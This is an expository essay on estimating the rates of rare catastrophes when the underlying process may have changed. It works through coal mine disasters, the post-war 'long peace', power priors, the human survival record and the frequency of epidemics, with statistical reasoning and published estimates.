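In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past data are an unreliable guide to the effects of a new policy, because economic models describe people's behaviour, which depends partly on the policies they expect. He concluded, in a passage that Rossi quotes, that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

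The standard example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for inflation to be high when unemployment is low. Until the 1970s many economists and policymakers thought this relationship was stable, which suggested that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 used theory to predict that the relationship would break down, even though the data still looked stable. They argued that workers and firms would come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, so unemployment would return to its earlier level. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. Maheu and Gordon use this case to show why a forecaster needs to be able to raise the probability of a break by judgement.

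Successful policy can also hide a relationship that still exists. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates whenever low unemployment would otherwise push up inflation. If it does this perfectly, inflation stays on target whatever happens to unemployment, and the data show no correlation between the two. A forecaster who concluded that low unemployment doesn't raise inflation would be wrong as soon as the bank stopped responding. Similarly, a long record without disasters may partly reflect the precautions people took, so it is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

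Responses can make a forecast too high as well. In August 2022 the Bank of England correctly anticipated a rise in energy prices but not the government's response, so it overestimated inflation. Investors who discover a pattern in prices trade on it, and their trading can make the pattern disappear.

### Too few observations after the break

The methods that weight, combine or choose windows estimate the new level from data that arrive after the break. Economists tested them on daily, monthly or quarterly series. Boot and Pick could check more than 500 monthly forecasts for each series. Rossi advises forecasters to test whether a model still predicts well rather than whether its parameters have changed, because a model's forecasts can get worse without a parameter break or stay accurate after one. That test also requires plenty of recent outcomes.

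A record of catastrophes contains very few events. Suppose a disaster used to happen once a century on average, and a break raises the rate tenfold, to 0.1 a year. There is still a 37% chance of no disaster in the first ten years after the break, in which case a forecaster who watched only the count would see nothing unusual.

The formula for w also becomes misleading when new data are scarce. As n2 approaches zero, the best weight on the old average approaches 1, however large the shift, because there are almost no new data to use instead. The old average's expected squared error is still at least d². To do better, the forecaster has to estimate d from knowledge of what has changed.

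## Mine disasters and wars: has the rate of rare events changed?

Between March 1851 and March 1962, British coal mines had 191 disasters that killed ten or more people. Statisticians have long used this record to test methods for finding a change in a rate, and *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018) calls it a modern benchmark. The rate fell from 3.1 disasters a year in the 41 years to the end of 1891 (127 disasters) to 0.9 a year in the next 71 years (64 disasters).

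A change-point model assumes that the rate was λ₁ until some break year and λ₂ afterwards. At a rate of λ, the probability of k disasters in a year is λᵏ × exp(−λ) / k!. Multiplying the probabilities of all 112 yearly counts gives the likelihood of the whole record. For each break year, the likelihood is highest when λ₁ and λ₂ equal the average yearly counts before and after it, so a statistician can try every year and compare the likelihoods.

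In the yearly counts from Reed College's *British Coal Mine Disasters*, the best-fitting change in the disaster rate comes at the end of 1891. The record is about 10¹⁵ times as probable with separate rates before and after that date as with a single rate of 1.7 disasters a year. Trying every year as the break makes a good fit by chance more likely, but not nearly enough to explain a factor that large.

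The fall in the rate is more certain than its date, since a break at the end of 1886 is still about a third as probable as one at the end of 1891. *Hidden Markov Model Applications in Change-Point Analysis* (2012) allows for two breaks and puts them at 1886 and 1947. Only four of the 191 disasters came after 1947. According to *Product Partition Dynamic Generalized Linear Models* (2021), most studies find one break between 1885 and 1895 and another around 1945.

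### What lowered the rate

Parliament passed Coal Mines Regulation Acts in 1872 and 1887. In 1986 Adrian Raftery and V. E. Akman suggested that two other changes might have helped make disasters rarer. Miners' productivity began to decline at the end of the 1880s, and the Miners' Federation emerged in 1889. We can't tell from the yearly counts which of these changes contributed. The counts also aren't adjusted for the size of the industry. If the number of miners grew while disasters became rarer, the risk to each miner fell by a larger proportion than the number of disasters did.

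The fall may have been gradual. *Variational Inference for Gaussian Process Modulated Poisson Processes* (2014) describes a decline spread over 1870 to 1890, and *Approximate simulation-free Bayesian inference for multiple changepoint models with dependence within segments* (2010) also finds some support for gradual change. *Locally adaptive smoothing with Markov random fields and shrinkage priors* (2015) favors a sharp drop, partly because of what historians know about safety regulation. Using that outside knowledge is reasonable, but it means the sharpness of the drop is no longer independent evidence that regulation caused it.

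### How long a change stays hidden

These studies used the whole record, but *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation* (2017) processes the counts in order, as if they were still arriving. Estimates that used no later data were very unstable. The estimated date of the break settled at the 41st year, 1891, only when the method could use 25 years of later counts, so a forecaster relying on it would have had to wait until about 1916.

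Someone who already knew the two candidate rates could have told them apart much sooner. If the rate has really fallen from λ₁ to λ₂, the logarithm of the odds in favour of λ₂ grows each year by an average of

λ₂ × ln(λ₂/λ₁) + λ₁ − λ₂.

For a fall from 3.1 to 0.9 disasters a year, this expression is 1.09 a year, so the counts favour the new rate by 20 to 1 after about three years. The expression is proportional to the rates, so if disasters had been a hundred times rarer, falling from 0.031 to 0.009 a year, the same strength of evidence would have taken about 280 years to accumulate.

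### The long peace

Many scholars believe the world became more peaceful after the Second World War, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the "long peace". Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, restates his 2018 analysis, which found that the change could still be luck.

He used the Correlates of War dataset, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Among wars with more than about 7,000 deaths, one ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare, so a few huge wars account for most of the deaths, and long stretches without a huge war are normal.

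Clauset called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, as a quarter of the 95 recorded wars did. Nine large wars began between 1823 and 1913, ten between 1914 and 1939, and five between 1940 and 2003. To see what a constant process would produce, he kept the dates on which the wars began and drew each war's size at random from the 95 recorded sizes. A period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939 appeared in 62% of these simulated histories.

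That percentage is high partly because the quiet period could fall anywhere in the simulated record. If 24 large wars were scattered at random over the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 years would be about 10%. By this measure the long peace is more unusual, though luck remains a plausible explanation.

Clauset also extended the simulations into the future, assuming that large wars would continue at the post-1939 rate of one every 12.8 years. That rate would have to hold for about another 100 years before the pattern became statistically distinguishable from chance. Even if no large wars occurred at all, the time needed would be only a few decades shorter.

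The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion about wars on the scale of the two world wars. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, he puts their historical rate at one or two a century and estimates that another 70 to 75 years would have to pass without one before we could conclude that the rate had fallen. The rule of three gives much the same answer. At two a century, or 0.02 a year, it takes 150 years without such a war to rule out the old rate. Counting from the end of the Second World War in 1945, that would be 2095.

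### A real decline could easily escape detection

Failing to find a change is weak evidence that nothing changed. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, calculated how often a test would detect a real decline in the 61 years after 1950. For wars that had been starting at a rate of 0.59 a year, the test would detect a 30% decline less than half the time.

Clauset's large wars are rarer than that. Their rate before 1940 was 0.16 a year, which would give about ten in the next 64 years if nothing changed. By the criterion that Spagat and colleagues use, a decline would be statistically significant only if there were four or fewer. If the true rate had halved, there would be a 41% chance of four or fewer large wars, so the test would probably miss the change.

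Clauset accepts that the small number of wars limits what his test can detect. He argues that any change since 1945 "cannot have been a dramatic shift". The record does make a tenfold fall in the rate of war very unlikely, because five large wars would then be far more than expected. But it is compatible with a halving, which many people would consider dramatic.

### Why other studies find a change

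Researchers who do find a break have mostly measured something else or used different data. In a 2018 blog post for the University of Oslo, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort used Clauset's data but looked at how deadly wars were instead of counting large ones. He searched the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths for the date when their sizes changed most clearly, and found February 1965, during the Vietnam War. On his fitted curves, the share of these wars that killed more than 70,000 people fell from about 35% to 12%.

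Hjort gives a p-value of 0.007 for this difference, meaning that if nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur only 0.7% of the time. But he calculated it for a date his search had already picked out, which makes the result look stronger than it is. A more general test did not rule out a constant distribution, and he acknowledges that the range of plausible dates for a change is very wide.

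In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Nygård, Hjort and Cunen later modelled all 95 wars instead of only the deadliest, and found 1950 to be the most likely date of the break. Nygård told the research magazine Apollon that wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as earlier ones. Hjort added that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

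A third approach allows for several breaks. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) put wars in order of their starting dates and looked for changes in size, ignoring the time between them. They first tried their methods on artificial data. One procedure located real breaks well but reported many in data that had none, while another made this mistake less often. They therefore had most confidence in breaks that both procedures found.

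In the Correlates of War data, these came just before the First World War and just after the Second. This timing is consistent with a real decline after 1945, but it also suggests that the first half of the twentieth century was exceptionally violent. The size of the apparent decline therefore depends heavily on the comparison period. Large wars, as Clauset defines them, were about half as frequent after 1939 as in the whole period before it, but only about a fifth less frequent than between 1823 and 1913.

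Spagat and colleagues object to the Correlates of War list of wars between states. For much of the period, it covers only states that Britain or France recognised, so it shows no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. They instead used Project Mars, a dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, each with at least about 500 battlefield deaths. The nineteenth century looks much more violent in Project Mars than in the Correlates of War list.

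In these data, wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year up to 1950. At that rate there would have been about 82 wars between 1951 and 2011, but there were 49. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would be below 0.0001. For wars above the median size, about 4,200 deaths, the corresponding probability is just over 0.03. For the largest quarter of wars, the researchers found no good evidence of a decline, though their test had little power to detect one. The evidence of a decline is therefore strong for wars in general but weaker for the larger wars that matter most to a forecaster of catastrophes.

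Dividing war deaths by world population makes the decline look stronger. Van Weezel's *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no decline in the raw sizes of wars, but some evidence that the risk of dying in battle has been lower since 1947. Deaths per person are a sensible measure of the danger to an average person, but Clauset warns that they are less suitable for deciding whether the process that causes wars has changed, because the population has grown so much that a constant process would appear to be in decline.

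### Evidence from outside the counts

Historians can offer reasons for a break around 1950. Spagat and colleagues cite research showing that American leaders had given little serious thought to limited war before Korea. During that war, each side tried and failed to take over the other half of the country, which showed both sides how risky such attempts were. The superpowers kept arming and fighting through allies, but with more restraint.

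This evidence deserves some weight because it doesn't depend on the number of wars since 1950. It is still vulnerable to hindsight, since historians who know that no third world war followed may find it easy to identify a turning point. Clauset points out that a full account must also include causes that make war more likely, such as nationalism or the collapse of alliances. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he says a model with information on who fought, where and why might shorten the wait of a century or more.

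The most recent figures are less reassuring. *Conflict trends* (2026), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, counts 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946. Eight were between states, up from four the year before. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) reports that only 13 of the 65 killed more than 1,000 people in battle that year, so most would not appear in Clauset's data. But the war between Russia and Ukraine killed about 91,700 soldiers in 2025, more than three times his threshold for a large war. Neither one such war nor a few quiet decades can show that the rate of large wars has changed.

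### The power prior

A forecaster often has even less data, perhaps one event in a long old record and none since the time when the process may have changed. The power prior is one way to use such a record. It gives the old data a weight *a* between 0 and 1. According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), *N* old observations count as roughly *a* × *N* new ones.

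Suppose there were k0 events in T0 old years and k events in T new years, and let r be the yearly rate. The likelihood of the old record is proportional to r^k0 × exp(−rT0). Raising it to the power a gives r^(a·k0) × exp(−a·rT0). The forecaster multiplies this by the likelihood of the new record, r^k × exp(−rT), and by an initial prior, which describes beliefs about r before seeing either record. A common choice is Gamma(0.5, 0), which is proportional to r^(−0.5) and is meant to contain little information. The result is a gamma distribution with a mean of

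(0.5 + a·k0 + k) / (a·T0 + T).

The table shows this estimate for one event in 1,000 old years and none in 20 new years. The last column uses a different initial prior, under which all rates are equally plausible, so the 0.5 in the formula becomes 1.

| Weight a | Old years counted | Estimated yearly rate | Estimate with the other prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
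| 0.01 | 10 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

Discarding the old record (a = 0) makes the estimate 17 times as high, although no event has occurred in the new period. The increase comes from a lack of data and the choice of prior, not from evidence of danger. The estimate is half an event in 20 years, and that half comes entirely from the prior. The 95% range for the rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 a year to 1 in 8, so the average of 0.025 means very little.

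Discounting the old record would raise the estimate even if the change had made the world safer. Suppose an operator closes its most dangerous plant and then has 20 years without an accident. A forecaster who discards the old record because conditions have changed would get the same 0.025 as one who thinks conditions have become worse.

*Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves that, for a broad class of models, if a is estimated from the data, it goes to zero as the data accumulate whenever the old and new data differ at all. If they agree completely, the estimate still doesn't settle at 1. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) likewise finds that data can justify ignoring the old record completely, but never counting it in full.

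When events are rare, the data hardly help. The probability of twenty years without an event is 98% at a yearly rate of 0.001 and 67% at a yearly rate of 0.02. Both rates fit the quiet period well, so the forecaster has to choose the weight based on knowledge of what changed.

### The mixture forecast

A forecaster with that knowledge can use it more directly in a mixture forecast, like the one that allows for future breaks in economic series. If the old rate is r0, the new rate is r1 and the new process holds with probability p, then

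yearly risk = (1 − p) × r0 + p × r1.

Suppose the old rate is 0.001 per year, the new rate would be 0.02, and there is a 10% chance that the process has changed. The yearly risk is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029, almost three times the old rate. About 70% of that risk comes from the possibility that the process has changed, even though it probably hasn't.

This forecast makes the forecaster's assumptions easier to criticise. Someone who thinks 0.0029 is too high can argue that a change is less likely than 10%, or that it would raise the rate by less. With a power prior, both disagreements would appear only as a different choice of a.

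The probability p should change as new years pass. If there are k events in T years, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × (r1/r0)^k × exp(−(r1 − r0)T),

where the odds are p/(1 − p). The table shows the effect of years without an event.

| Years without an event | Chance that the new process holds | Yearly risk | Share of risk from the new process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.0029 | 69% |
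| 10 | 8.4% | 0.0026 | 65% |
| 30 | 5.9% | 0.0021 | 56% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 0.0013 | 25% |

After thirty years without an event, the chance that the new process holds has fallen only from 10% to about 6%, and the yearly risk is still twice the old rate. A single event would multiply the odds of the new process by 20, so an event at the start would raise that chance from 10% to about 69%.

The table assumes that any change in the process came before the quiet years began, but the process may also change later. A yearly chance of about 0.2% that the old process gives way to the new one would offset the reassurance from each quiet year, keeping p at 10% however long the quiet lasts. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) allows for later changes much as Maheu and Gordon's economic model does, by assigning a probability to every possible date for the last change, and uses the coal disasters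 as an example.

A quiet period is stronger evidence against a high rate of disasters than against a low one. If the new rate were 0.1 a year, thirty years without an event would reduce the 10% to 0.6%. If it were 0.005 a year, the same thirty years would reduce it only to 9%.

The forecast also depends heavily on the new rate, which the forecaster can't estimate from the quiet years. With p at 10%, a new rate of 0.005 gives a yearly risk of 0.0014, while a rate of 0.1 gives 0.0109. The forecaster has to estimate the new rate from its causes, such as the volume of injected water in Oklahoma, or from places where the new process is already operating, such as South America in the case of Antarctic bird flu.

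## Human pandemics and humanity's survival record

Large wars are rare, but human extinction has never happened, so its rate can't be calculated from past cases. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead used the length of time humanity has survived to put an upper bound on the risk from all natural causes combined. Because our ancestors had to survive every natural danger, this method includes dangers nobody has thought of, which would be missed by adding up known ones such as asteroids and volcanoes.

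### Two hundred thousand years without an extinction

The oldest modern human fossils from Ethiopia date from about 195,000 years ago, so our species has survived for roughly 200,000 years. If natural extinction has a constant yearly rate r, the chance of surviving T years is exp(−rT). A high r would make our survival very unlikely, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set two limits on how unlikely they allow it to be.

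The first limit is a 1 in 10 chance of surviving for T = 200,000 years. Setting exp(−rT) = 0.1 gives rT = 2.30, so r is about 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000 a year. The second limit is a one in a million chance. Setting exp(−rT) = 0.000001 gives rT = 13.8, so r is about 0.000069, or 1 in 14,000 a year. A natural extinction rate above 1 in 87,000 a year is therefore unlikely, and one above 1 in 14,000 is almost impossible. The rule of three, which allows a 5% chance, gives a bound of 1 in 67,000.

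The bounds depend on when the record starts.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Rates above this are unlikely | Rates above this are almost impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

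The last row is the least relevant to our species. The genus *Homo* survived the extinction of several of its species, including the Neanderthals, because others remained, but only one is left now.

These bounds apply only to extinction. A plague that killed half of humanity would leave the survival record unbroken, so a forecaster can't use the record to estimate how often such plagues occur.

### Survivorship bias

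Only survivors can look back on their own record. If humans needed a very long time to develop language, writing and science, then anyone able to date fossils would find a long history of survival, however dangerous that history had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this could distort the bounds by adding a second event to the model, the moment when humans become able to study their own past. They considered only histories in which that moment came before extinction.

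In the simplest version, the step to science has the same chance of happening every year. The distortion is largest when that chance is so small that the step would normally take far longer than 200,000 years. The likelihood of a rate r then changes from exp(−rT) to (1 + rT) × exp(−rT). The 1 in 87,000 bound becomes about 1 in 51,000, and the 1 in 14,000 bound becomes 1 in 12,000.

The effect is this small because, in a dangerous world, the few species that develop science before dying out must do so early. If the extinction rate were 1 in 1,000 a year, scientists would typically find that their species had survived for about 1,000 years, not 200,000.

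The bias becomes severe only if an early start for science is practically impossible. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, every scientist would see a record at least that long, and its length would provide no evidence about r. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it overconfident to give early science a lower probability than that. They add that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. But making art and tools is very different from dating fossils, so this evidence is only suggestive.

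Other species provide a better check, because their survival has little to do with whether humans exist to study them. The highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for a typical mammal species is equivalent to 1 in 560,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres may occur as often as once every 17,000 years, but they don't necessarily threaten extinction. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past 2 million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

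### Which risks the bound covers

Survivorship bias therefore weakens the bound only slightly. A more serious limit is that the bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the past few hundred thousand years. It is still valid for risks that have fallen, though higher than necessary. It may be far too low for risks that have risen, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear weapons and man-made climate change. They describe natural disease as a boundary case, since a pathogen can arise naturally and then spread further because of modern technology.

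The length of humanity's survival record doesn't help rule out a recent increase in risk. If the annual risk of extinction by disease had risen to 1 in 100 a century ago, humanity would still have had a 37% chance of surviving until now.

The old record can still show how much the risk must have changed for a higher estimate to be right. Suppose a forecaster claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone. For that to be true, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by more than 14, using the most cautious bound, or by more than 870, using the record of the whole genus. A factor of 14 is not outlandish, since earthquakes in parts of Oklahoma became about a hundred times as frequent, and disease may have driven amphibians extinct at thirty times the earlier rate for all species. But faster spread alone would not cause extinction, because many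 infections fade as their hosts become scarce. The forecaster would also have to explain how the disease reached and killed the last scattered survivors.

Manheim (2018) had already objected to this use of the historical record in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*. Earlier analysts had reasoned that the largest natural pandemics must be rare because history contains almost none. Manheim argues that they ignored selection bias in the historical data and the fact that the risk changes over time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite this work for both the worry about survivorship and the possibility that travel turns a local danger into a global one.

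Manheim concludes that the risk is more uncertain than the record suggests, not that it is high. Still, a small chance of a much more dangerous process can dominate a mixture forecast. To refine the forecast, the forecaster needs evidence about what has changed and whether it raises or lowers the risk.

### Counting epidemics since 1600

Epidemics that don't cause human extinction leave a record that can be counted. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled one that begins in 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths divided by the world population and by the epidemic's length in years. The influenza pandemic of 1918–20, the most intense in their data, killed 5.7 people per thousand per year.

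They fitted a curve to the intensities of epidemics from 1600 to 1945. Towards the upper end of the curve, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. They assumed that this curve had stayed the same throughout, but let the number of new epidemics vary. If H is the share of epidemics at least as intense as the 1918 pandemic, and n epidemics begin in a given year, then

chance of at least one that intense = 1 − (1 − H)ⁿ.

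Averaging this over 20-year periods, they found that the yearly chance had varied between 0.11% and 0.89% since 1600.

| Event and period | Average interval |
|---|---|
| 1918-scale pandemic, at the rate around 1918 | 181 years |
| 1918-scale pandemic, at the rate of 2000–2019 | 877 years |
| 1918-scale pandemic, if new diseases emerge three times as often | 292 years |
| Epidemic as intense as COVID-19, at the rate of 2000–2019 | 129 years |

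The paper originally estimated the present interval between 1918-scale pandemics at 400 years. The table uses the corrected figures, which the journal published in *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023).

By this estimate, a 1918-scale pandemic is now about a fifth as likely in any year as it was in 1918. A standard method that assumes the risk was constant over the whole record therefore overstates the current danger. It gives an interval of 235 years between such pandemics, which would make today's risk almost four times the estimate from recent data.

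The projected increase has a weaker basis. Marani and colleagues took the threefold rise from research that found small outbreaks of new diseases had become more common between 1940 and 2000. When events are rare, three times as many epidemics means roughly three times the chance of an extreme one, so the expected interval falls from 877 years to 292. But the tripling is a scenario for the coming decades rather than a trend in their own data, where epidemics were less frequent in 2000–2019 than around 1918.

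Better detection could also explain part of the rise in small outbreaks. Laboratories can now identify infections that doctors in 1940 would have recorded as an unexplained fever, or not at all. *When models and reality clash* (2024), by the University of Leeds research project REPPARE, makes this criticism of a different pandemic model, from the company Ginkgo Bioworks. It argues that outbreaks have become easier to detect and that their reported frequency and death toll may now be stable or falling. Marani and colleagues accept that changes in reporting affect the early part of their record, but think recent monitoring is systematic enough for their estimate of today's risk. That is a reasonable defence of the 877-year figure, but not of the tripling, which depends on comparing years with very different standards of detection.

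Their method also can't show whether epidemics now spread further or kill more people once they begin, because it assumes a fixed curve for intensity. They fitted the curve to data that end in 1945, before mass air travel and most modern vaccines, so it doesn't reflect any effect of either on intensity.

*Estimated future mortality from pathogens of epidemic and pandemic potential* (2023) uses simulations instead and puts the chance of a pandemic with a death toll like COVID-19's at 2–3% a year, or one every 33 to 50 years. That is roughly three times the rate implied by one every 129 years, though the two studies measure size differently, one by total deaths and the other by deaths per year.

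The disagreement grows for events beyond anything on record. In a conference abstract written before the correction, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to pandemics that would kill most people in the world, and estimated an average interval of less than 12,000 years between them. At that rate, more than 16 would have struck in the past 200,000 years. Human survival doesn't rule this out, since some people could have lived through each one. But the estimate extends the curve to about a hundred times the intensity of the 1918 pandemic, and the present rate can't have applied when people lived in small, scattered groups.

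### Does more travel raise the risk?

Travel between those groups was slow and rare, but today it is fast and common. The history of the chytrid fungus suggests that this change should make human pandemics more dangerous. The evidence on people supports that prediction for some changes in connectivity but not for others.

Singer, Thompson and Bonsall (2021), in *The effect of the definition of ‘pandemic’ on quantitative assessments*, modelled ten regions of 1,000 people each, where an infected person infects two others on average and occasionally travels to another region. In this model, more travel and more connections between regions always raise the probability of a pandemic, but the effect levels off. By their formula, an epidemic in one region has about a 43% chance of starting another in any particular neighbour at the standard travel rate. With ten times as much travel, the chance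 is 99.6%, so further travel can hardly raise it.

At that point, only luck at the start can prevent a pandemic. The first infected person may recover before infecting anyone, or the outbreak may die out after a few infections. If each case leads to two more on average, this happens with probability 1/2, so the probability of a pandemic cannot exceed 50% per introduction, however much people travel. Where all travel passes through a single hub, this probability levels off at a higher level of travel, and cutting travel reduces the risk more.

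Clemens and Ginn tested a related question on real pandemics. In *Global Mobility and the Threat of Pandemics* (2020), they asked whether countries with less international travel before a pandemic suffered less from it. Their model suggests that reducing travel only buys time. If infections abroad grow at a rate of b a day, and a country had cut its incoming travel by a fraction q, the disease arrives later by

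delay = −ln(1 − q) / b days.

Halving travel halves the number of infected arrivals, but only until infections abroad double, which happens soon. If infections grow exponentially at a rate of b = 0.18 per day, a 50% cut in travel delays the disease's arrival by 3.9 days, a 90% cut by 12.8 days and a 99% cut by 25.6 days.

In the basic model, the delay does not reduce the final number of infections. The share F of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies F = 1 − exp(−R₀F), where R₀ is the average number of people that one case infects when everyone is susceptible. F therefore depends only on R₀, and not on the arrival date or the amount of earlier travel. With R₀ at 1.5, F is 58%.

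The influenza pandemics that began in 1889, 1918, 1957 and 2009 fit this fairly well. Halving earlier travel was associated with a delay of one or two weeks and no detectable fall in deaths. Even a 90% reduction was associated with a delay of only one or two months. In 1918, places that the virus reached later sometimes fared worse.

These results are good evidence that moderate permanent limits on travel wouldn't help much, but weaker evidence that connectivity doesn't matter. All four outbreaks became pandemics, so we can't tell from them how many others stayed local for lack of travellers. The places compared were also already connected to the rest of the world. As Clemens and Ginn acknowledge, a delay can still save lives if doctors learn to treat the disease in the meantime.

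Travel might even protect people. Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Increased frequency of travel in the presence of cross-immunity*, modelled a mild strain of a disease followed by a severe one, where infection with the mild strain gives some protection against the severe strain (cross-immunity). In their model, frequent travel spreads the mild strain to more places and leaves more people partly immune, so the severe strain is less likely to cause a major epidemic.

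Suppose, as a simplification, that each case of the severe strain would infect three people in a population with no immunity. If 80% of people in a region have had the mild strain, and this prevents 90% of later infections among them, each severe case infects only 3 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.84 people, and the severe strain dies out. In a region that the mild strain never reached, each case still infects three people. If the mild strain prevents only 30% of later infections, each severe case infects 2.28 people even in the first region, and travel mainly helps the severe strain to spread.

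Cross-immunity may help explain why older people died at a lower rate than younger ones in 1918, since many of them had lived through the pandemic of 1889–90. Thompson and colleagues suggest that it may also help explain why no pandemic in the following century was as severe. But their model represents no particular disease and uses no real travel data. In a later model by Singer and colleagues, including Thompson, cross-immunity generally made the risk rise more slowly as travel increased.

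The protection fails when the two strains have too little in common, when the severe one arrives first, or when no milder relative is circulating. Katherine Fenstermacher, an influenza researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said in The Daily Beast's *Stuck on a plane beside a sick person* that some animal flu strains with pandemic potential have no mild version circulating among people. Thompson said in the same article that, for pathogens unlike any seen before, it is "almost certainly true" that air travel has increased the danger.

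### The Americas after 1492

The largest human example of sudden contact began in 1492. European ships carried smallpox, measles and other diseases to the Americas, where people had never been exposed to them. Estimates of the deaths vary widely, but by many of them most of the Indigenous population died within about 150 years. War, forced labour and hunger contributed. As with the frogs, the diseases were old, but they could now cross an ocean to a population without immunity from earlier exposure.

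The difference in population size made the exchange of diseases more one-sided. A disease that leaves its survivors immune needs a steady supply of new hosts, so it persists best in a large, connected population. Europe, Asia and Africa together had accumulated many diseases well adapted to people, and the Americas received several of them in quick succession.

If a forecaster calculates the rate of natural pandemics from the past 500 years, including these epidemics raises the estimate, especially if the forecaster also assumes that many deaths in the 1500s went unrecorded. The higher estimate probably overstates the present risk, because almost everyone now belongs to one connected population, and no other population of comparable size has been isolated from its diseases. A few small isolated groups remain in great danger from outside infections, but their losses would barely change a worldwide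 rate. Marani and colleagues' record begins in 1600, so it leaves out the earliest of these epidemics.

Ending the isolation therefore caused a catastrophe when the populations first met, but afterwards it left fewer people who had never been exposed to common diseases. The travel studies find so little effect because they compare degrees of contact in a world that had long been connected, whereas the Americas went from almost no contact to regular contact.

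The epidemics in the Americas should still count as evidence, because nobody alive has immunity to a pathogen that has only ever infected animals. Such a pathogen usually spreads less well between people at first, because it has not adapted to them as smallpox had. But it can adapt to a new host, as bird flu appears to have done in seals and sea lions. The epidemics are poor evidence of how often this will happen, but better evidence of how much harm a disease can do when nobody is immune to it or able to treat it.

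### Medicine and engineered pathogens

Treatment is one of the largest changes since then. Marani and colleagues wanted to measure how diseases behave without medicine, so they excluded epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended and fitted only data up to 1945. A forecaster estimating deaths, rather than how dangerous the pathogens are, should expect medicine to reduce deaths below the level those data imply.

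Public health measures can also hide the severity of a pathogen. COVID-19 had killed 0.33 people per thousand per year when Marani and colleagues made their calculation. They cite modelling for some countries in which unrestricted spread would have killed up to eight times as many people. Applied worldwide, that factor gives an intensity of 2.63 deaths per thousand per year, almost half that of 1918, which they expect only once in 523 years. The same kind of virus could therefore do far more damage than the recorded death toll suggests if governments responded less well next time.

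Laboratories have changed the process in a way that raises the risk, because people can now create or release pathogens that would not have appeared naturally. Humanity's record of surviving natural pandemics, however long, cannot put an upper bound on this risk, and estimates of it come mostly from judgement. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports an informal survey of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk.

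| Outcome before 2100 | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 billion deaths | 5% | 10% |
| Human extinction | 0.05% | 2% |

The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the three researchers behind the survival bound, estimates that the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is 0.01% from natural pandemics and 3% from engineered ones. His definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

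The figures for natural pandemics, 0.05% and 0.01%, are consistent with the survival record because both are below 0.11% a century, which is equivalent to a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year. The figures for engineered pandemics can't be checked against that record. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) explains that estimates for unprecedented developments have to rely mainly on experts' subjective judgements. A ratio of 40 or 300 between the two kinds of risk therefore reflects these experts' opinion of how important the change is, rather than a measurement of it.

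Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) take a more concrete approach in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They start with an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidents in US research on potentially pandemic pathogens had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year of causing a global pandemic. They double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. This gives a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

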